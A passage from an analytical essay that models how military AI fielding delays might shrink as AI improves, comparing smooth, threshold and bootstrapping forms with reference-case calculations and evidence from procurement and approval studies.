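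Until that moment, units are still receiving systems that took the full six years to field. Their best system in year 5.2 dates from about nine months before year 0 and is 1.5 doublings below today's frontier. Fielded capability then jumps by about five doublings. The systems that appeared in the two and a half years between the old system and its replacement are never worth fielding, because a better one reaches units before each of them would. By year 6, fielded systems are eight doublings above today's frontier and only four behind that year's frontier, compared with 12 before the jump.

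Whether overtaking happens depends on the pace of AI progress. At one doubling a year or slower, this curve produces none, because the delay never shrinks by more than one year per calendar year.

Astronomers have studied the same problem for interstellar probes, where a later, faster spacecraft may pass one that left decades earlier. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, estimates that the top speed of vehicles doubled about every 15 years between an 1804 steam locomotive and the Voyager 1 probe. If a journey would take 100 years with today's technology and speeds keep doubling at that rate, waiting 33 years to launch gives the earliest arrival, about 55 years from now. Waiting no longer helps once the journey would take less than the doubling time divided by ln 2, which is 21.6 years. In the reference case, the compressible delay halves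 every 1.73 years, so the same formula gives 2.5 years, as before.

*Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) discusses a stronger claim, that a later probe will always arrive first no matter when the earlier one leaves, but concludes that an optimum launch date exists. The equivalent claim about fielding delays, that a system started later will always be fielded first, cannot hold for long. A delay that starts at six years and has a floor of one can fall by at most five years, so it cannot keep shrinking by more than a year per year for five years.

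An army that knew how fast the delay would fall would skip the year-0 system and wait for the one from year 1.7. Real armies don't know this, and if the delay fell slowly, an army that had stopped work on the year-0 system would have given up a usable capability for no gain.

### Easier systems or faster fielding work

The formula W/s(x) doesn't specify whether the speed s depends on the system or on the date. If s rises because newer systems are easier to integrate, each system keeps the delay it had when it appeared, as all the calculations above assume. The year-0 system still needs custom software in year 3, however good the newest models are by then.

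But if AI speeds up fielding work in general, every project in progress benefits. Work on the year-0 system goes faster in year 3 because the staff have better tools. Automating procurement, as Davidson suggests in *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*, would speed up fielding in this way.

Let r(u) be the speed of fielding work at date u, relative to today. If a system needs W years of work at today's speed and has no fixed time, units get it at the date T for which

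∫ r(u) du = W

with the integral running from t to T. Differentiating both sides with respect to t gives

dT/dt = r(t) / r(T)

Speeds are always positive, so T always rises with t, and systems arrive in the order they appeared. Adding a fixed one-year delay after the work changes the denominator to r(T − 1) but doesn't change the conclusion.

Mathematicians call this a threshold delay, because it ends when the accumulated work reaches a set amount. Humphries, Eremin and Wang (2025), in *Practicalities of State-Dependent and Threshold Delay Differential Equations*, compare it to a conveyor belt. If someone places one bag a second on a long belt and the belt then doubles its speed, two bags a second reach the far end until all the bags from the slow period have arrived. The bags arrive closer together but in the same order. *Fast Shortest Path Routing in Transportation Networks with Time-Dependent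 Road Speeds* (2014) proves that vehicles also keep their order on a road where the speed changes over time but is the same for everyone.

In the reference case, suppose that each system needs five years of compressible work, done at rate e^(0.2x), and then one fixed year. Since x = 2t, a system that appears at date t finishes its compressible work at the date S for which

e^(0.4S) = e^(0.4t) + 2

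and units have it a year later. The target arrives in year 6.6, almost the same date as before. But the year-0 system arrives in year 3.7, not in year 6. Systems that appeared before year 0 also speed up if they are still in the queue, so for them six years is now only the time they would have taken at today's speed.

The table gives the capability of the best system in units at each date, in doublings above today's frontier.

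| Year | Fixed delay | Easier systems | Faster fielding work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −6.0 | −6.0 | −3.9 |
| 4 | −4.0 | −4.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 10.9 | 11.0 |

The difference between easier systems and faster fielding work matters to someone assessing a war in year 5, when the two cases are more than seven doublings apart, but a forecaster who cares only about the target could ignore it. The warning signs also differ. With easier systems, the force looks as slow as ever until it suddenly jumps ahead. With faster fielding work, it starts to catch up within about a year of year 0, and fielded capability briefly grows at six doublings a year.

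The two causes also leave different evidence. If AI speeds up fielding work, older systems already in the queue should arrive ahead of schedule, and so might equipment that contains no AI, such as trucks and radios. If new systems are merely easier to integrate, the older ones should take as long as they always did.

Both could happen together. Let w(t) be the work that a system appearing at date t requires, measured in years at today's speed. With a fixed year at the end,

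dT/dt = (r(t) + dw/dt) / r(T − 1)

A newer system now overtakes an older one only if the work it requires is falling by more each year than staff can complete in a year, so faster staff make overtaking less likely. If the work shrinks as 5e^(−0.2x) and the speed at which staff complete it grows as e^(0.2x), overtaking stops with systems that appear in year 0.9. That is about ten months sooner than if the work shrinks but staff get no faster. The target arrives in year 6.1.

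These calculations assume that fielding offices can use frontier AI as soon as it exists. If they have to rely on AI that the military has already fielded, the speed-up starts later.

### What the floor does

The first ten doublings in the reference case cut the delay by 4.3 years. The next ten cut it by only seven months, because the delay is already down to 1.7 years and cannot fall below the one-year floor. An army could save almost as much time as those second ten doublings do by shortening the floor from one year to six months, and every system would benefit at once.

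If the initial delay stays at six years, the date at which units get the target depends on the floor as follows:

T = 5.8 + 0.86F

Each year added to the minimum fielding delay postpones the target by about ten months. With a three-year minimum, units reach the target in year 8.4.

Near the floor, the delay is almost fixed at one year. Units in the reference case end up about two doublings behind the frontier, and better AI can barely narrow that gap. Davidson's worry about slow procurement therefore still applies, but less strongly, because the lag is 30 years of progress at the old rate instead of 90.

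The floor has little effect on overtaking. It adds the same time to every system, so it drops out of dT/dt, and if the compressible part stays at five years, the last system to overtake another still appears in year 1.7. Heller's probes are slightly different because the speed of light sets their floor and also makes speed gains smaller as a probe gets faster. For a probe that would take 100 years to reach Alpha Centauri with today's technology, this shortens the best wait from 33.1 years to 32.8.

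The delay can stop falling even if none of its steps has a fixed length. In one version of Novikov's model, the learner also forgets, and its learning levels off when it forgets as fast as it learns. A fielding office could reach a similar limit if staff turnover, new security rules and new enemy tactics created problems as fast as AI solved the old ones. The delay would appear to have reached a fixed minimum, but the office could lower that minimum by keeping its staff longer or changing its rules less often.

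### What a smooth average can hide

The total delay can appear to fall smoothly even if no single stage does. Suppose the five compressible years consist of five one-year stages, and AI eliminates each one abruptly, at 0.5, 1.8, 3.5, 6.0 and 11.5 doublings. The total delay always stays within about six months of the exponential curve. An analyst with a few dozen noisy observations would probably see a smooth decline.

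The difference affects the order in which individual systems arrive. When the target appears in year 5, one stage remains, so its delay is two years and it arrives in year 7. A system that appears nine months later does not face that stage and arrives in year 6.8, before the target. Under the smooth curve, no system appearing this late could overtake an earlier one.

Psychologists have found the same problem in studies of human learning. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, examined 25,280 learning curves from an online brain-training program, each with 500 scores on one of four tasks. A single smooth power law explained more than 99% of the variation in the average curve for every task. But several power laws in sequence fitted individual curves much better, which suggests that people shifted abruptly from one strategy to another. Performance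 usually dipped at the shift before rising above its old level. An office that replaces its testing methods could also slow down at first, then become faster than it was before.

Sudden changes can disappear from an average when they happen at different times. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* points out that people may discover a rule suddenly but at different moments, so the group average rises gradually. Similarly, if ten procurement offices each automate their security reviews all at once, but in different years, the average delay across the force will fall gradually.

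Averaging can also change the apparent shape of the curve. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) describes a long debate over whether individual learning is exponential even though averages look like power laws. Averaging the stages of a single delay can have a similar effect. Suppose half of the compressible time is paperwork, which shrinks with k = 0.35, and half is integration with old equipment, which shrinks with k = 0.05. The average k is still 0.2, but the target's delay rises from 1.7 years to 2.6, which is close to what the power law gives. By then the paperwork takes less than a month and the integration takes a year and a half. A forecast based on the average k would be too optimistic because the slow stage makes up most of the compressible time that remains.

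### Published models

No published model appears to make military fielding delay an explicit function of AI capability. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson says that if delays to broad adoption get shorter for more advanced AI, AI's impact will take off faster than its capabilities. Under the exponential form, for example, the frontier takes 2.5 years to go from five doublings to ten, while fielded capability takes 1.3 years. Davidson doesn't give such a function, though, and says that the report's measures of impact leave out various possible delays.

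Civilian models come somewhat closer. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) gives each of three waves of AI its own S-shaped adoption curve, so later and more capable AI can spread at a different speed. But it assigns each wave's speed rather than deriving it from capability. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes a model of computer vision in which required proficiency and the cost of customisation determine whether a firm adopts AI, not how long adoption takes.

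The closest published model is probably Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, which comes from an investment firm and concerns businesses. A firm can deploy AI now, run a pilot or wait to see how the technology develops. A system deployed now captures only a share ρ of later progress at the frontier. Faster expected progress makes waiting more attractive relative to deployment when

aP > ρ(a + d)

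where a is the firm's current ability to use AI, d is the ability it would gain by deploying now, and P is the probability that deploying later will be profitable. If P is 90% and deployment would raise the firm's ability by a quarter, the condition holds whenever the installed system would capture less than 72% of later progress. This describes when a firm chooses to commit, while L(x) describes how long fielding takes, so a military model would need both.

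Tewari's model also suggests that systems never worth fielding in the reference case could be worth piloting. A pilot is better than waiting if its lessons are worth more to the organisation than it costs. An army could therefore try out the year-0 system with one battalion, even if it expected to field the year-1.7 system instead. The pilot would be worthwhile only if its lessons carried over to the newer system.

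## A delay that drops at a threshold

A smoothly falling delay assumes that every gain in capability makes AI a little easier to field. Some writers expect most of the delay to disappear at once instead, when AI becomes able to join an organisation as a new employee does. An army would not have to rebuild its software and procedures around such an AI, because the AI would adapt to them. The simplest way to write this is as a step:

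L(x) = 6 if x < θ

L(x) = 1 if x ≥ θ

Here θ is the threshold, in doublings above today's frontier. The remaining year is the floor.

### AI as a new employee

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the idea in 2024 in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compared GPT-4, a leading model at the time, to a clever recruit who arrived five minutes ago and has read none of the company's documents. He expected later models to learn about an organisation as a recruit does in the first month, to operate a computer, and to work on one project for weeks. He called such a model a "drop-in remote worker".

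Before weaker models are useful, companies have to do a lot of tedious work changing their workflows and building software around them. Aschenbrenner thought this work might take longer than developing the drop-in worker. In that case, a model that hardly needed fitting would overtake older models that companies were still fitting into their workflows, and the economic value of AI would jump.

Davidson made a related point in 2023 in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Automating a fifth of a job is hard because its tasks are interdependent and workplaces are set up for one person with full context to do them all. Businesses normally take decades to reorganise so that the tasks can be separated. Davidson thought AI might go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in only about three years. That would leave no time to reorganise, so AI that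 could take over part of a job might arrive only slightly before AI that could take over all of it.

Davidson guessed that AI would take about ten years to spread from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, because workers would resist and people would be cautious about handing over decisions. But he also thought superhuman AI might quickly overcome these barriers, for instance by persuading regulators in good faith that wider use would cure diseases. He also suggested that developers might keep their best systems for their own research and then suddenly start deploying them. To an army, this would also look like a threshold, but the cause would be the developer's decision rather than easier integration.

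David Krueger, an AI researcher who started the nonprofit Evitable, takes the argument furthest in *The real AI deploys itself* (2025). He grants that real-world frictions will slow AI for the foreseeable future, but argues that they won't slow "real AI", which would be at least as good as top human scientists and would fit into a company as easily as a star employee. Enough expert labour can already remove much of the friction, he argues, and real AI would make that labour plentiful. AI companies could offer free AI consultants to plan the integration and a free month's trial of an AI workforce. Copies of the AI could also share what they learned, so experience in one office would help in the next.

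### How far the argument applies to armed forces

Krueger's examples come from business, as does Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker, although his series goes on to forecast a decisive military advantage from AI. Krueger discusses friction from experimentation, integration, trust and regulation, which don't all apply equally well to a military.

The comparison with a new employee applies best to integration, at least for office work. Armies move officers between posts every few years, so their headquarters are used to newcomers who learn the job from files and colleagues. An AI that could learn the same way might take over supply planning within weeks, though it would still need access to classified documents, computers on the right network and an officer to answer for its decisions. The comparison does not hold for AI inside a missile or a drone, where integration means fitting software to particular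 sensors, chips and batteries, then proving that the whole weapon is safe.

Krueger expects AI to learn a lot from a few trials by thinking hard about which ones to run. This would help an army at peace, but military trials also have to convince people who did not build the system. For example, an AI might need only three test firings to perfect a guidance system, but the safety board might still require thirty.

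Krueger thinks AI would overcome distrust partly through salesmanship and partly because holdouts would see their competitors adopting it. Competition puts much less pressure on an army in peacetime, because an army may not discover that it has fallen behind until a war starts, while a company that refuses AI can lose customers within months. Salesmanship could backfire, since an AI that is good at persuading officers to rely on it would probably alarm counterintelligence staff.

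For regulation, Krueger's example is Uber, which broke laws as it expanded and became so popular that opposing it looked politically risky. A defence contractor can't copy this, because its customer is the government that makes the rules. It could still use AI to lobby and to get through paperwork faster. A government can also waive many of its own rules in a single order, but the resulting drop in delay would not depend on how capable the AI is.

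A fall from six years to one is therefore close to the best case for the argument. If AI removed the integration work but the trials and the caution remained, the delay might fall only to three years.

### The step in the reference case

The table shows when units have the target, or something better, for several thresholds.

| Threshold θ | Delay falls to one year | Delay falls to three years |
|---|---|---|
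| 8 doublings | Year 6 | Year 8 |
| 12 doublings | Year 7 | Year 9 |
| 16 doublings | Year 9 | Year 11 |
| 20 doublings | Year 11 | Year 11 |

With θ = 8, the target is already above the threshold when it appears in year 5, so units have it a year later. With θ = 12, the target falls short of the threshold and takes the full six years. But the frontier reaches 12 doublings in year 6, and units have that better system in year 7, four years before the target would have arrived. If M is the delay above the threshold, the date is

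T = max(θ, 10)/2 + M

or year 11, whichever is earlier. A threshold 20 doublings away gives no improvement on a constant delay, and if the delay falls only to three years, the same is true at 16. Lowering the threshold below ten doublings doesn't bring the target forward either, because the target still has to be invented.

Fielded capability changes more sharply. With θ = 8 and a delay that falls to one year, units still receive six-year-old systems until year 5, and their best system is two doublings below today's frontier. Then the first system above the threshold arrives, and fielded capability jumps by ten doublings. If today's best AI can complete a task that takes a person eight hours, units go at once from AI that can do two-hour tasks to AI that can do tasks that take a person about a working year. Under the smooth exponential curve, the jump was about five doublings.

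The size of the jump is the pace of AI progress multiplied by the fall in the delay, wherever the threshold lies. Here, two doublings a year times five years gives 10 doublings. At four doublings a year, the jump would be 20 doublings. Systems that appear in the five years before the threshold are never worth fielding, while under the smooth curve the same is true of two and a half years' worth of systems.

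An analyst who measured the fielding delay every year up to year 4 would find six years each time and have no warning of the jump. When the drop is sudden, it also hardly matters whether AI makes new systems easier to field or speeds up all fielding work. If AI finished all the outstanding fielding work in year 4, the whole queue would reach units in year 5, but the best system in it would be the same as if AI had only made new systems easier to field.

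As under the smooth curve, an army could lose by waiting if the drop in delay comes late. Suppose it expects a threshold at eight doublings and starts no new projects after year 0, but the threshold is 20 doublings away. Older projects keep delivering until year 6, when units have today's frontier AI, and then nothing arrives for five years. Just before the wait ends in year 11, the army is ten doublings behind where ordinary fielding would have put it.

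### Whether earlier AI removes the step

One reader replied to Krueger's post that less capable AI would lead the world to largely adapt before real AI existed. The reader argued that after another year of progress, AI would still be good at some things and poor at others, and would take real work to integrate, but it would be so cheap and fast at so many tasks that large companies and new ones would do that work. Krueger thought this too optimistic about the near term, though he agreed that frictions might start to disappear before real AI arrives.

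The reply is stronger for companies than for armies. In the reference case, units don't have today's frontier AI until year 6, which is a year after the jump if θ = 8.

Wide use of earlier AI would not remove the step by itself, either. With θ = 20, units already have AI ten doublings beyond today's frontier when the threshold system reaches them, and fielded capability still jumps by another ten. The step shrinks only if the delay has already fallen. If earlier AI had cut the delay to two years, a further fall to one year would produce a step of about two doublings. Earlier AI could shorten the delay if fielding it left behind things that later AI can use, such as clean data, security approvals and officers who know how to supervise an AI, but custom software that works around one model's weaknesses would not help.

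### Many separate thresholds

A force might also have a different threshold for each task or unit, and cross them one at a time. Economists have long used this idea to explain why useful inventions spread slowly. In 1966 Paul David applied it to mechanical reapers in the American Midwest. A reaper cost the same on any farm but saved more labour on a large one, so it paid only above a certain acreage. For example, if a reaper costs $20 a year to own and saves 50 cents an acre, the threshold is 40 acres. If the cost falls to $15, farmers with 30 to 40 acres start buying too. Each farmer switches abruptly, but the number of reapers rises gradually because farms vary in size.

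Other economists had blamed such lags on the slow spread of information. In *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, David (2003) recalls that he deliberately assumed fully informed buyers to bring out a different explanation. Differences between adopters have since become a standard explanation, as Young (2006) notes in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*.

Suppose that, in the reference case, military work consists of many tasks whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 20 doublings, and that the delay for each task falls from six years to one at its threshold. Each year, fielded capability then jumps by ten doublings in a tenth of the tasks. Averaged over all tasks, it grows steadily by three doublings a year from year 1 to year 11, with no jump, while the frontier grows by two. Half of the tasks have AI at the target level or better by year 6, 70%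 by year 8 and all of them by year 11.

When the target appears, half of the tasks face a delay of one year and half face a delay of six, for an average of 3.5 years. A forecaster who used that average would predict year 8.5. The true average date is about year 7.3, because in many of the slower tasks a better system is fielded before the target would be.

The average can also mislead a commander whose operation needs several tasks done together. If the operation depends on four tasks with thresholds drawn at random from this range, the highest threshold will average 16 doublings, and a task with that threshold has to wait until year 9.

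*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), the computer-vision study behind the Brookings article on the "last mile", gives an idea of how widely real thresholds vary. The researchers identified 414 visual tasks in US businesses, such as checking trays for missing items. They surveyed people familiar with the tasks about the accuracy each one requires, then compared the cost of an AI system that accurate with the cost of the labour it would replace. Automation was worth the money for tasks that account for only 23% of the wages paid for this work. A bakery with five bakers, for instance, would save about $14,000 a year by automating the inspection of its ingredients, but engineering a full system would cost almost $1.8 million, not counting maintenance.

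Some tasks were not worth automating even with a $1,000 system, while others justified spending more than $100 million. Across that range, Svanberg and colleagues found that costs have to fall exponentially for the share of tasks worth automating to rise linearly. If each doubling of AI capability cut costs by the same percentage, each would make a similar additional share of tasks worth automating, much like the evenly spread thresholds above. Even with free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, the share worth automating rose no higher than 49%.

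These thresholds are far apart because each task needs its own system, with its own fixed cost. A drop-in worker would be a single system that learned many tasks, so one advance could push many of them past their thresholds at once. Sharing a system among many users can have a similar effect. Brookings reports that if AI providers served whole industries at competitive prices, it would make sense to automate up to 88% of visual tasks, measured by pay, even if the AI didn't improve. Reapers may have spread partly this way. In *Beyond the Threshold*, Olmstead and Rhode (1995) found a surprising number of small farmers among the early buyers, and local markets and cooperative exchanges for reaper services helped the machines spread quickly. They concluded that a separate threshold for each farm was a poor model.

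An army could share AI more easily than competing farms or firms could, because one headquarters could run a planning system for every brigade. But size alone would not make every task worth automating. According to Brookings, even a firm with more than a million workers, roughly the size of the US active-duty forces, could not justify automating the last 15% of its visual work.

Partial use of AI would make the steps even more gradual. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, models firms that choose how accurate a system to pay for. Good accuracy is fairly cheap but near-perfect accuracy can be enormously expensive, so the cheapest arrangement is often to let AI do part of a task and keep people for the rest. At the level of single firms, about 11% of the pay for visual tasks was worth saving with AI, mostly through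 partial automation. Li and colleagues expect such arrangements to last, which counts against the idea that AI will replace whole workers at once.

Neither vision study measures a delay, and both assume the costly custom engineering that a drop-in worker is supposed to make unnecessary. They are good evidence that thresholds differ when every task needs its own system, but much weaker evidence about AI that can learn a job on arrival.

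### Whether capability arrives in surges

The delay might also drop suddenly if AI goes from failing at a task to doing it reliably within a few months. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Matthias Mertens and colleagues at MIT, looks for such sudden gains. The March 2026 version covered over 3,000 work tasks and 17,000 evaluations, and by July the study had grown to 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 evaluations.

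The tasks come from a US Department of Labor catalogue of occupations. The researchers kept the tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They collected up to two written examples of each task and gave every example to five of 41 AI models. People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. Overall, 60% of answers scored 7 or more.

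The study then fits the same kind of curve as METR does. Here β is the change in the log odds of success when tasks become ten times as long.

If β is steeply negative, the success rate falls sharply beyond a certain task length, and each improvement in AI makes only a narrow range of additional tasks feasible. If β is close to zero, AI improves at short and long tasks together. The July version puts β at −0.27, against −1.08 for METR's tasks. If an AI succeeds at 60% of tasks of some length, METR's slope implies 34% success on tasks ten times as long, while the July version's slope implies 53%.

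With a flatter slope, each doubling of task length also raises the success rate on a given task by less. Going from 50% to 90% success takes about 7 doublings with METR's slope and about 27 with the flatter one. At METR's pace since 2024, 7 doublings take less than two years. In the MIT data, task length doubles every 2.7 months, so 27 doublings take about six years. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

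The gap between the two slopes is probably real. Errors in the reported task times could flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Dropping METR's shortest tasks changes its slope only to −0.99. The slopes more likely differ because METR's tasks mostly have definite answers, while the MIT tasks are ordinary office work in which an answer can be more or less acceptable. Military staff work looks more like the MIT tasks.

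This makes it less likely that AI will suddenly become competent at a large block of staff work. The fielding delay could still drop suddenly, because a force that requires 95% success will keep a system in testing at 94% and approve its successor at 95%. At the pace in the MIT data, gaining that last percentage point takes about six months, but it could shorten the delay by years.

AI might also reach the thresholds for different kinds of work at about the same time. Average success ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. If a force applied one standard to all its work, these broad categories could meet it within about two years of each other at the study's rate of progress. Individual tasks surely vary more, and a force would almost certainly set different standards for a repair manual and a target list.

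The study cannot test the drop-in worker argument directly, because every prompt contained all the information the task required. The models did not have to find the right file, use unfamiliar software or work out over several conversations what a colleague wanted, which is most of what a new employee learns in the first month. A closer test would put successive AI models into the same unfamiliar headquarters without a briefing and measure how long each took to become useful.

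## Fielded AI that speeds later fielding

The smooth and threshold forms let the delay fall as soon as better AI exists anywhere. In the bootstrapping form it depends on fielded capability y, because a procurement office can use only the AI that it has permission to use. With the same exponential curve as before, the delay becomes

L(y) = 6 if y ≤ 0

L(y) = 1 + 5e^(−0.2y) if y > 0

so it stays at six years until units have something better than today's frontier AI.

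Fielded AI creates a feedback loop when an army's own staff use it to help field later systems. Contracting staff can use it to organise bids, compare them with the requirements and flag inconsistencies. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) lists all three uses. Test engineers can use it to draft test plans, and compliance staff can use it to prepare the evidence for an authorization to operate (ATO), the security approval that software needs before it can run on a US government network. The next system then gets through these steps sooner. Because that system is more capable, it does more of the work of fielding the one after it.

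### The loop in the reference case

Units get today's frontier AI in year 6, so y does not rise above zero before then. Every system that appears in the first six years starts with a six-year delay. If each project keeps the delay it starts with, the target, which appears in year 5, arrives in year 11, the same date as under a fixed delay.

The loop then starts to shorten the delay, but too late to bring the target forward. By year 7.7, units have AI about 3.5 doublings above today's frontier, and a system that appears then takes 3.5 years to field. When it arrives in year 11.2, fielded capability jumps from 10.5 doublings to 15.5. The smooth curve produced the same jump six years earlier, in year 5.2. The loop would help much more with a more distant target. AI 20 doublings above today's frontier would arrive in year 12, compared with year 16 under a fixed delay.

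The target arrives sooner if newly fielded AI also speeds up projects already under way. Suppose, as before, that each system needs five years of compressible work and then one fixed year. The work now goes at the rate e^(0.2y) once y is above zero. A system that appears at date t finishes its compressible work at the date S for which

∫ e^(0.2y(u)) du = 5

with the integral running from t to S, and units have it at T = S + 1.

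The speed of the work depends on y, which depends on when earlier work finished. Because of the fixed year, the AI in use during year 8 finished its compressible work in year 7, so we can calculate one year at a time. From year 5 to year 6, work on the target goes at the old speed and completes one of the five years of work needed. Another 1.2 years of work are completed in the next calendar year, and 1.9 in the one after that. The remaining 0.9 takes about four months. After the fixed year, the target arrives in year 9.3.

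The table gives the best capability in units at each date, in doublings above today's frontier.

| Year | Fixed delay | Loop, new projects only | Loop, all projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 14.6 |
| 11 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 19.3 |
| 12 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 21.8 |

Bootstrapping doesn't help until the first full delay has passed, unless some systems take a faster route. Even when it speeds up every project, units see no benefit until after year 7. When fielding offices could use frontier AI as soon as it existed, the same calculation put the target at year 6.6, so relying on fielded AI delays the target by 2.7 years.

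The catch-up is also temporary. When the loop speeds up all projects, fielded capability grows by more than six doublings between years 9 and 10 but by only 2.5 between years 11 and 12. By then, the units' gap is close to two doublings, the smallest that a one-year minimum delay allows.

One objection to this model is that much of the fielding work happens outside the government. Contractors build the security measures and write up the evidence for them, and they may be able to use frontier AI years before the army can. Suppose half of the compressible work depends on x in this way and half on y, and each project keeps the delay it starts with. The target then arrives in year 8.8 instead of year 11. The true split is unknown and would differ between a commercial chatbot and a missile.

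### If each generation halves the next delay

In a simpler version of the loop, an army fields one system, then starts on the next with that system's help. If the first takes six years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the delays are 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 years, and so on. These delays always add up to less than 12 years, so there would be no limit to the number of generations the army could field in that time.

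A floor removes this result. With a floor of F years, and a compressible part that shrinks by a factor q each time, the delays follow

L(n+1) = F + q(L(n) − F)

and the first n generations take

nF + (L(1) − F)(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q)

years in total. If F is zero, the total approaches L(1)/(1 − q), which is 12 years here. If F is above zero, the term nF grows without limit.

| Generation | Delay, no floor | Arrival | Delay, one-year floor | Arrival |
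|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 years | Year 6 | 6 years | Year 6 |
| 2 | 3 years | Year 9 | 3.5 years | Year 9.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 years | Year 10.5 | 2.25 years | Year 11.8 |
| 4 | 9 months | Year 11.3 | 1.6 years | Year 13.4 |
| 10 | 4 days | Year 12.0 | 1.0 years | Year 20.0 |

The halving is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. If each generation cut the next delay by a tenth instead of half, the limit without a floor would be 60 years. The rule also shortens the delay sooner than the exponential curve does. Under the rule, the delay falls to 3.5 years as soon as today's frontier AI arrives, while on the exponential curve it is that short only when units have AI 3.5 doublings better.

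Even an endless series of generations would not give the army unlimited capability, because it cannot field systems beyond the frontier. In the reference case, the frontier is at 24 doublings in year 12 regardless of what the army does, so an army with no delay left would have a system at that level. Runaway growth in fielded capability would require the frontier itself to accelerate, for instance through feedback in AI research.

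A floor on fielding delay rules out infinitely many generations in a finite time, but generations could still follow each other quickly. With a floor of one month, the army would eventually field about twelve generations a year. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a similar limit on how fast robots can build more robots, set by the shortest time needed to build a complete production loop.

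### Starting the loop with office software

To speed up fielding, AI only has to reach the people who do the contracting, testing and accreditation. It does not have to be a weapon or a command system. These people mostly work in offices, and office software is much quicker to field than a drone. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT to its approved tools for unclassified work, after months of security testing. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a small Pentagon task force that puts technical experts into units to help them use its AI platform.

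To put this in the model, let c be the number of years that office staff wait for frontier AI. When a project starts at date t, the staff have AI at level 2(t − c), which sets the project's delay. The table shows when units would have the target or something better.

| Office staff wait for frontier AI | Target or better in units |
|---|---|
| No wait | Year 6.7 |
| 1 year | Year 7.0 |
| 2 years | Year 7.5 |
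| 3 years | Year 8.2 |
| 4 years | Year 9.2 |
| 5 years | Year 10.2 |
| 6 years | Year 11.0 |

An army whose office AI is one year behind the frontier gets almost all the benefit it would get with no delay. The first year or two of office delay makes little difference because the compressible part of the target's delay is already short by year 5. If office AI can do all of the compressible work, it would therefore be a very cheap way to speed up everything else an army buys.

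### What could break the loop

Separate networks could limit how much fielded AI speeds later fielding. An assistant on an unclassified network can't read classified test results. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study of military software approvals for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that some offices keep even unclassified ATO documents only on classified systems. A system that handles sensitive intelligence may also need approval from the intelligence agencies, which have their own networks and procedures. If office AI could reach only half of the compressible work and the other half took as long as it does today, a one-year office delay would put the target at year 9.0 instead of year 7.0.

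Rules can also keep people in the process. Contractors can assess the security of a system, but only a government official can accept the risk and issue the ATO. In contracting, federal rules require independent, documented judgment from human evaluators, according to Washington Technology's *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (2026). Neither requirement forbids staff from using AI to prepare a decision, but someone still has to read the material and reach a view, and the time this takes is part of the floor on fielding delay.

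The rules for using AI in contracting are also unsettled. As of October 2026, no federal acquisition rule covered how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (Robles, 2026) reports that one company has sued over an Army contract worth about $450 million, alleging that the Army used AI inappropriately in choosing the winner. If courts side with such companies, the Army might have to repeat evaluations, which could add months to a process that AI had shortened by weeks.

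The queue for review is probably the most likely problem. Carroll reports that one authorizing official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with a handful of staff, and that at least one programme faced a backlog of more than a year. AI that helps vendors write submissions makes the backlog worse unless it helps reviewers just as much. Suppose reviewers can clear 100 submissions a year and AI raises the number arriving from 90 to 150. The backlog then grows by 50 a year, and after two years a new submission waits a year for review.

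AI might help reviewers too. Carroll suggests that agencies publish their security requirements in a form software can read and have AI agents continuously attack systems to find weaknesses, so that officials rely less on long checklists. AI agents could also find earlier assessments for officials to reuse, which would help systems spread from one service to another. Carroll would try these agents on low-risk, unclassified systems first and permanently exclude nuclear command systems, so AI might speed up fielding later for some systems than for others, and for some not at all.

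### Whether fielded AI has shortened approvals

No published measurement appears to show that AI already in military use has shortened the approval of later systems. There are plenty of usage figures, but they are weak evidence about fielding delay. For example, GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times* reports that more than half of the Pentagon's 3.3 million users have tried its AI platform. Some of that use doesn't bring weapons into service any sooner, such as the writing of reports to Congress described in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026).

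The best timings are for single tasks. The Air Force Test Center has an AI tool that drafts test plans, hazard analyses and other documents that engineers must finish before a flight test. Cloys reports in *From weeks to minutes* that one tester used it to draft a set of operational test measures in under two hours, with less than five minutes of human input at the start. The task had previously taken more than 20 hours. Another user's tool drafts a rough cost estimate in under a minute, a task that used to take several people hours.

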